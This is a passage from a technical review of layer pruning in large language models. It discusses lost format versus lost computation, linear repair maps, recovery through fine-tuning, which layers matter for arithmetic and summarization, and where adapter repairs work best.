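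But the pruned model fails far more often, so both kinds of error become much more common, which these shares don't show. The full model gets 10.6% of the problems wrong, and the pruned and fine-tuned one gets 70.6% wrong. If the samples are representative, errors of logic alone rise from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and errors of calculation alone from 1.5% to 16%. About two thirds of the additional failures are therefore errors of logic alone, and about 30% involve a miscalculation, so lost arithmetic is part of the damage but probably not the largest part.

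### Lost format or lost computation

The single-digit test rules out competition from other tokens and the build-up of errors over a long answer as explanations, but the pruned model may still have computed the sum. Its final state might contain the right digit along directions that the unembedding's digit rows don't pick up, as Gemma4-12B's states contained the second digit of 52. A probe trained on that final state could test this. If the probe recovered the digit, the removed layers would have been needed to convert it into a form the unembedding can read. If it did no better than a probe on the numbers in the prompt, the pruned model probably no longer computes the sum.

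Attempts to repair the gap with a simple map give some evidence for lost format. Suppose a researcher removes layers l+1 to l+n. The next layer should receive h(l+n), but it now receives h(l). Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, run the full model on sample texts, record both states, and find the matrix M that minimizes

‖M h(l) − (h(l+n) − h(l))‖²

summed over all tokens. They then insert h(l) + M h(l) at the gap. This is an ordinary least-squares regression, with no further training.

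Other methods restrict the map. *Prune&Comp* (2025) multiplies the state by a single factor, because removing a layer leaves it at the wrong size. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate factors along a fixed set of directions. Yun and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the same seven of its 32 layers each time.

| Repair at the gap | Average on nine multiple-choice tests |
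|---|---|
| None | 42.6% |
| One scale factor | 47.3% |
| Separate factors along fixed directions | 53.3% |
| Unrestricted matrix | 60.0% |
| Full model, for comparison | 67.8% |

Guessing would average about 36%, so the unrestricted matrix raises the model's advantage over guessing from about a fifth of its normal size to three quarters. Kaplan found a similar order of methods when mapping layer 12 to the output layer, where correcting the scale helped but an unrestricted matrix helped more.

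Like Kaplan's matrix, this one can't bring in information from other positions, so whatever it restores must already be linearly decodable from the state below the gap. This suggests that much of the loss on these tests comes from a mismatch in format. But the matrix may also reproduce the linear part of the removed layers' computation, so the experiment doesn't completely separate format from computation.

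The choice of layers matters almost as much as the repair. Removing a different set of seven layers, chosen by Block Influence, left the model at 57.1% without any repair. The tests are also multiple-choice, where pruned models do best, and *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* warns that complex reasoning could still suffer. Inserting the matrix into the pruned Qwen model and repeating the single-digit test would be more informative. A return to nearly 96% would mean that restoring the arithmetic mostly required a change of format.

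The two accounts are compatible. He and colleagues explain why a given error in the hidden state does more harm in generation than in a choice among four letters, but not whether the answer is misplaced in that state or missing from it. Shrestha and colleagues show that some answers are already wrong at the first token, but they infer the loss of computation from outputs alone. For multiple-choice questions, the linear repairs suggest lost format. For arithmetic, lost computation seems more likely, because a quarter of the single-digit answers were still wrong after fine-tuning that could adjust all the remaining layers.

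### What fine-tuning restores

Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on ordinary web text, a step they call healing. They compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove. One removed the block of layers whose input and output were most similar, and the other removed the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, the second method did badly, but after healing the two were about equally good. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where layers were removed instead of teaching the model new knowledge. These results don't prove that the removed layers did nothing else, since MMLU may not test what they did.

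Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned model on better material, the full model's answers to about 90,000 general prompts. With eight of its 32 layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct regained about 90% of its original performance on seven classification tests, but only 63.4% on four generation tests. Guessing accounts for some of the classification figure, but without it the model still keeps roughly 84%, well above the figure for generation.

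The generation average combines very different results. The same Llama model kept 76% of its GSM8K score and 75% of its news summarization score, but only 39% of its score on one of the two coding tests.

To give recovery a better chance, they then trained all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to the GSM8K training problems, and tested them on new problems of the same kind. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%, but more than half of the solutions it was trained on were wrong. For Llama and Qwen, 86% and 94% of the solutions were right, so wrong solutions can't explain much of their shortfall.

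The pruned models can regain more ability than these scores show. With eight layers missing, Llama scored higher on GSM8K after the general training (60.1%) than after training on GSM8K itself. Mistral also did better after the general training, at about 18%. The GSM8K training covered only about 7,500 different problems, with eight solutions to each, which may be too narrow to rebuild a general ability.

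More training helped with some tasks and hurt others. Ten times as much general data raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 33% to 54% of its original value but lowered its scores on a coding test and on summaries, so the average barely changed. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the GSM8K score from 33% to 42%. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public Llama model with half its layers removed that had then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems. Its developers reported stronger results after several more stages of training, so the 23.9% score doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

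The damage is much smaller when only a few layers are removed. With two layers removed by Block Influence, Qwen kept 80% of its generation performance after fine-tuning, and Llama kept 86%. But removing about a tenth of the layers makes generation only 8% to 13% faster, while removing a quarter makes it about 30% faster.

### Which layers matter most

With healing, Gromov and colleagues could remove about half of the layers from Llama 2 models before MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, compared with about 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in the Qwen models. In nearly all of these models, the last layers changed the hidden state so much that removing the final layer was a bad choice. This fits the earlier evidence that the last layers make unusually large updates in the output format.

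They also depend on the task. Song and colleagues found that looking up a value in a list relied mainly on the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where removing one layer could cut accuracy by 80 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 cut accuracy on GSM8K by around 50 points or more. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain single layers sharply lowered math and coding scores, though these layers differed between Qwen and Mistral. The quality of summaries changed little. In Llama, the layers near the middle that mattered most for GSM8K also mattered for single-digit arithmetic.

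Song and colleagues removed the attention heads in layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, one at a time and found a few whose loss cut accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points. They call these reasoning heads. But no layer comes after them, so they can affect only the next token. They could just as well be doing the last step of conversion or keeping a wrong token from ranking first. As with early exit, one wrong token can be enough to make the model fail a math problem.

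Summarization isn't always robust to layer removal, either. When Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the top of Llama and fine-tuned it, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but less than 4% of its summary score. A simple division into lower layers for knowledge and upper layers for reasoning can't explain this result.

Errors do the most harm in very long answers. Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and found that almost every one mattered for competition math, where the model writes thousands of tokens.

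### The best place for a repair

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* that repairing the layers where the damage matters most can fail. They studied errors caused by typos and similar noise in the prompt, not by pruning, so their results apply to pruned models only by analogy.

For each layer, they measured three things:

- how much the noise changed the average hidden state, using 1 minus the cosine similarity
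- how often replacing the noisy state with the clean one restored the right answer
- how much it helped to train a small adapter, which adds a learned correction to the attention weights, in a window of about five layers

In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, where the second test was most reliable, clean states helped most in the early layers, roughly layers 1 to 8. The noise caused its largest changes mostly in other layers. Across layers, the rank correlation between the first two measures was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama. Neighboring layers behave so similarly that these correlations rest on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

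When the adapters worked at all, they worked best near the top of the model. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on noisy GSM8K problems.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| 5 to 9 | −0.9 | −6.4 |
| 15 to 19 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| 20 to 24 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 27 to 31 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues explain this by the difference between restoring a state and learning to correct it. Replacing a noisy state with the clean one inserts the right vector for that prompt. An adapter has to apply one learned rule to every prompt, including those without typos, and any side effect in an early layer passes through all later layers. On prompts without typos, adapters in earlier layers did change the later hidden states more.

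They also conclude that the causally important layers are the worst places for an adapter, but their results don't quite support this. In Phi-3.5, adapters in layers 0 to 9 did only moderate harm, while one in layers 10 to 14, above the main causal region, lowered performance by 5.3 points. In a repeat of the experiment, an adapter in layers 10 to 14 also did great harm in Llama, lowering performance by 12.2 points. It is safer to conclude that a layer's causal importance doesn't indicate whether a repair there will work.

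Most adapters had almost no effect on multiple-choice performance. As with pruning, the harm appeared mainly when the model had to write out its reasoning.

Their earlier tests gave misleading comparisons because they limited answers to 100 tokens and counted any cut-off answer as empty, which favored models that wrote less. One repair seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but with a limit of 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Pruning can also change how much a model writes, as when Mistral kept going after a valid answer, so a tight limit could distort the generation scores of pruned models too.
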